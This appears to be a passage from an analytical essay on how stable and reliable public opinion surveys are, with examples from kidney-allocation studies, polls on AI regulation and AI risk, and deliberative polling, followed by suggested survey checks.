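Boerstler and colleagues report that around 10–18% of answers on controversial pairs were unstable, although the averages for individual pairs range only from 10% to 14%. Only 5 of the 52 participants in the larger study were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

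People look more consistent on this measure than they would in a single repeat interview. Someone who departs from her usual choice 14% of the time, at random, will give different answers on two occasions 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). Even someone who tossed a coin all 20 times would score about 59% on average, because one patient would usually be chosen slightly more often than the other.

### Why people waver on close decisions

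People don't seem to have changed their answers because they rushed. On the hard pairs, they took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For pair B, for example, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the changes either, since the patients in one easy pair differed on as many features as those in the hard pairs, and stability was still 99%.

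A better explanation is that people waver when a decision is close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, then used those weights to score the patients. On the hard pairs, people whose scores for the two patients were further apart gave more stable answers (a rank correlation of 0.54). But this gap measures difficulty only indirectly, because nobody asked participants how hard each choice felt. Part of the correlation also comes from the method, since the model will tend to give two patients similar scores if a person splits her answers evenly when that pair is repeated.

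This instability makes a trade-off rate hard to measure. Suppose a woman would accept about nine months of delay for each percentage point of risk removed. She would probably accept two months and refuse 40 every time she was asked, but from those answers an interviewer would learn only that her rate is between 2 and 40. To narrow the range, the interviewer has to ask about eight or ten months, where she is most likely to waver. Boerstler and colleagues make the same point about kidney allocation, where the hard cases reveal the most about how a person decides but get the least stable answers.

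A person's answers can vary even when their preferences haven't changed. Someone who is indifferent between two patients, or whose preference between them is incomplete, could choose a different one each time.

### What carries over to AI policy

Participants in the kidney study saw all the relevant facts and chose between two clear options. Questions about AI policy use vaguer terms, and the facts can change between interviews, so answers about AI could well be less stable. They could also be more stable if people already have firm opinions. Boerstler and colleagues add that their samples were small and mostly American, and that doctors or patients might answer differently.

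The 10–14% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to AI surveys. The finding that people waver more on close decisions is more likely to carry over, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to medicine. Some people also change their answers to other moral questions. Boerstler and colleagues cite research by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8–20% of participants reversed their judgement about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

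### What random error does to a majority

Suppose a share p of people truly support a policy, and each person gives the opposite of her true answer with probability e. The support that a poll finds will on average be

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If true support is 60% and the error rate is 15%, the poll finds 0.51 + 0.06 = 57%. The formula can also be written as

q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

So random error shrinks the majority's lead over 50%, here from ten points to seven, but doesn't reverse the majority as long as e is below one half. A small sample can still produce the wrong majority by chance.

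Boerstler and colleagues note that 52.9% of answers on pair B favoured one patient, and argue that it is hard to be certain of this choice because people's answers were unstable. If the errors were random, they would have shrunk the majority, and correcting for them would raise the figure to about 54%. The sample size is a bigger problem, because with 52 people the margin of error is more than ten points either way.

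Random error distorts small minorities much more. If 5% of people truly wanted a permanent ban on advanced AI, a poll with 15% error would show 18.5%. Random error can also matter when a proposal needs more than a simple majority. A proposal with 64% true support would poll at 59.8% and just miss a 60% requirement.

A lopsided poll result limits how common such errors can be. In Gallup's forced choice between safety rules and speed, about 10% of those who picked a side chose speed. If errors were equally likely in both directions, the error rate was at most about 10%, because a higher rate would have produced a larger share for speed even if nobody truly favored it.

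Systematic changes in people's answers can reverse a majority. If 30% of a policy's supporters turn against it and only 5% of its opponents start supporting it, support falls from 60% to 42% + 2% = 44%. A change in wording, an accident or a persuasive speaker could cause such a shift.

### The same Americans in spring and summer

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a rare survey in which the same 1,241 American adults answered questions about AI regulation twice, first in February or March 2026 and again in June or July.

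| View | Spring | Summer | Average change within the same people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +3.4 points (95% interval: −0.3 to +7.1) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +12.5 points (95% interval: +9.0 to +16.1) |

The percentages include some people who took part in only one wave, so the differences between them don't exactly match the last column.

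The change on regulation was small enough to be due to chance, but individuals may still have changed their answers. The "too little" group would grow by three points if 3 in 100 people joined it and nobody left, or if 11 joined and 8 left. The center did not publish a test-retest correlation for this question, but it did publish one for the question on data centers, which was 0.55. If the correlation were the same for regulation, about 20% of people would have switched sides between the two interviews.

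The rise in opposition to data centres was systematic and has plausible causes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center mentions protests in dozens of states and decisions by New York and Texas to pause permits for large data centres. People may have learned about costs they hadn't considered or adopted an opinion that had become popular, but the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Polls that draw a new sample each time reveal even less about individuals. Pew and AP-NORC, polling seven months apart, found that almost the same share of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. The two polls asked different people, so the shares could match even if a third of Americans had changed their minds, as long as equal numbers moved in each direction.

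### Before and after an event on AI risk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured how an hour of argument changed people's answers. The event, at Harvard in March 2026, was about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. He spoke for 13 minutes, answered Kestin's questions and counterarguments for about 35, and then took questions from the audience.

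Before and after the event, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies faced little outside intervention. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The rise in the median looks larger than it was because each band is one step on a seven-step scale. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up, and 6 moved down.

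Random error would have moved about as many people down as up. If all six downward moves were random, perhaps six of the upward ones were too, leaving about 23 that the event probably caused.

| Prior familiarity with the topic | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
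| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The decline among experts comes from just two people. None of these figures can be generalized to the public, because attendees chose to come to an event with an alarming title and were already far more worried than most AI researchers. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may also have felt social pressure to report a higher risk after the talk. The study had no control group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker whose arguments they were testing.

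The survey also measured people's beliefs about risk rather than their willingness to accept delay. If someone's estimate of the risk rises from 50% to 70%, a slowdown that halves the risk removes 35 percentage points instead of 25, so at the same trade-off rate she should accept a 40% longer delay. Researchers who asked only about the delay could mistake this for a change in her values.

### Deliberative polls on AI

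The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s. Organisers survey a representative sample, give participants balanced information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that research by Fishkin and colleagues has often found substantial changes in average opinion and measurable gains in knowledge. It also reports that deliberation can reduce polarisation on complex policy questions.

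Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberative poll on Colorado's law on the use of AI to make decisions about people in areas such as jobs and housing. The poll compared 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado with control groups of 273 and 67. The control groups help separate the effects of deliberation from those of news during the study. For example, if support for a rule rose by ten points among participants and by four in the control group, deliberation would probably explain only about six points of the rise.

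In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held another deliberative poll, with 503 people in the United States and India, on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. But they were open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. An ordinary poll that asked only whether agents should handle money might have counted many of these people as opponents.

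Even a short exercise can change people's answers. In a series of online discussions described in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), participants said whether they supported a policy for AI assistants, evaluated each of its clauses, and then answered again. Support rose every time, which the paper treats as basic evidence of deliberation. Reading the clauses may have reassured people about what the policy did, but approving several reasonable clauses in a row could also have made them feel they should approve the whole policy.

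### Constructed preferences or reasonable learning

Some psychologists think people often construct a preference when asked for it, rather than recalling one they already have. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Paul Slovic, who is closely associated with this view, began with Sarah Lichtenstein in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets. In an invented example, one bet gives a 90% chance of winning $10 and the other a 10% chance of winning $90. Many people chose the bet they were likelier to win but then put a higher price on the one with the larger prize, a pattern called preference reversal. If these people had a fixed ranking of the two bets, both questions should have produced the same ranking.

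Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) later found a similar reversal between safety and cost. In one version of their experiment, people chose between a road safety programme that would reduce casualties to 500 a year for $55 million and one that would reduce them to 570 for $12 million. About two-thirds chose the safer programme, which implies they would pay at least $43 million for 70 fewer casualties, or about $600,000 each. Other people saw the programmes with one cost left blank and filled in the figure that would make the two equally good. Hardly any gave a figure that implied they would pay that much.

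The same thing could happen with the AI company's release decision. The company's head might choose a restricted release over a later one, which implies a rate above 6.4 months of delay per percentage point of risk. If an analyst then asked her to state her rate, she might say five months. She could repeat both answers a month later, so giving the same answers twice doesn't prove that someone has a single underlying rate.

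Supporters of deliberation see changes in people's answers more favourably, because they regard the first answer as a quick reaction and the later one as closer to what the person would think after considering the issue properly. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the result is then hypothetical, since it describes a better-informed public that doesn't exist. Participants also still choose from options that somebody else selected. Critics in sociology go further and regard public opinion itself as an artefact of the questions.

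The Harvard results fit both accounts. Newcomers changed their answers most, perhaps because they had the most to learn or because they had heard the fewest objections. Participants also became more confident, and those who raised their risk estimates tended to gain more confidence. Kestin and Soares interpret this as evidence that people updated their beliefs, but a one-sided speech could have the same effect.

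An experiment could help to distinguish learning from temporary preferences. Researchers would randomly assign people to hear the case for slowing AI either before or after the case against, and interview them again three months later. Learning would be the better explanation if both groups ended up with similar views, could explain the main arguments on each side, and still held those views at the later interview. If each group sided with whichever speaker it heard last, or drifted back to its original answers, the event probably produced temporary preferences.

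### How much stability a decision needs

A legislature that only wants to know the direction of policy can still use a poll if many people would change their answers. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% wanted to stop or slow AI development, while 19% wanted to keep the current pace or go faster. About 29% of respondents would have to switch sides to erase that lead. The largest shift on any AI question in Annenberg's two surveys was the 12-point rise in opposition to data centres, so a reversal within a few months seems unlikely without a major event.

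A numerical threshold in law needs more stable answers, but how stable depends on where the decision would change. Suppose a group's median trade-off rate is 8 months per point in spring and 12 in autumn. In the release example, restricted release is the better choice at both rates, so the decision stays the same. A move from 5 to 8 is smaller but reverses the decision, which changes at 6.4. Inconsistent answers can also bias the mean. If people with a true rate of 8 are equally likely to say 4 or 16, their mean answer is 10. This is another reason to prefer the median when errors are as likely to halve a rate as to double it.

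A regulator that reviews a rule every year can respond to lasting changes in opinion. To avoid reacting to noise, it could revise the rule only if the same people's answers have changed by more than chance would explain and those people still hold the new view in a later interview. The 3.4-point change on AI regulation would not meet the first condition. The change on data centres would, but the regulator would still need a later interview to check that it had lasted.

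The regulator should also check whether people's values have changed or only the facts. A rule may need to change when experts revise their estimate of how much risk a safeguard removes, even if the public's trade-off rate stays the same. Similarly, companies' policies can change when their rivals' behaviour changes.

Boerstler and colleagues argue that policies on issues as serious as kidney allocation should not rest on studies that never check whether people's answers change. The same caution would suit an irreversible decision, such as publishing a model that the developer can't recall once others have copied it.

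### Checks that a survey can include

1. **Repeat some questions.** Researchers could ask a few questions again after two weeks, in a different order and mixed with new ones. If the errors are random, the share of people who switch will be 2e(1 − e), so a share of 18% means an error rate of 10%. If 58% supported the policy each time, true support would be (0.58 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20) = 60%. This correction works only if similar numbers switch in each direction. If 15% turn against the policy and 3% turn towards it, opinion has probably changed.

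2. **Ask in two formats.** The same person could choose between two releases and also state the longest delay she would accept. If the answers conflict, the interviewer can show her the conflict and record how she resolves it.

3. **Record "don't know".** In Annenberg's spring survey, 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should lead on AI regulation, 52% chose the federal government and 15% chose the states. Leaving out the unsure group would turn 52% into 78%. A follow-up question could separate people who lack information from those who understand the options and find neither better.

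4. **Report ranges.** Each person could name a delay she would clearly accept for one point of risk and a delay she would clearly refuse. If the medians were 4 and 12 months, the typical person would reject immediate release, which is best only at rates below 2.4. But her range includes 6.4, so it would leave the choice between later and restricted release open.
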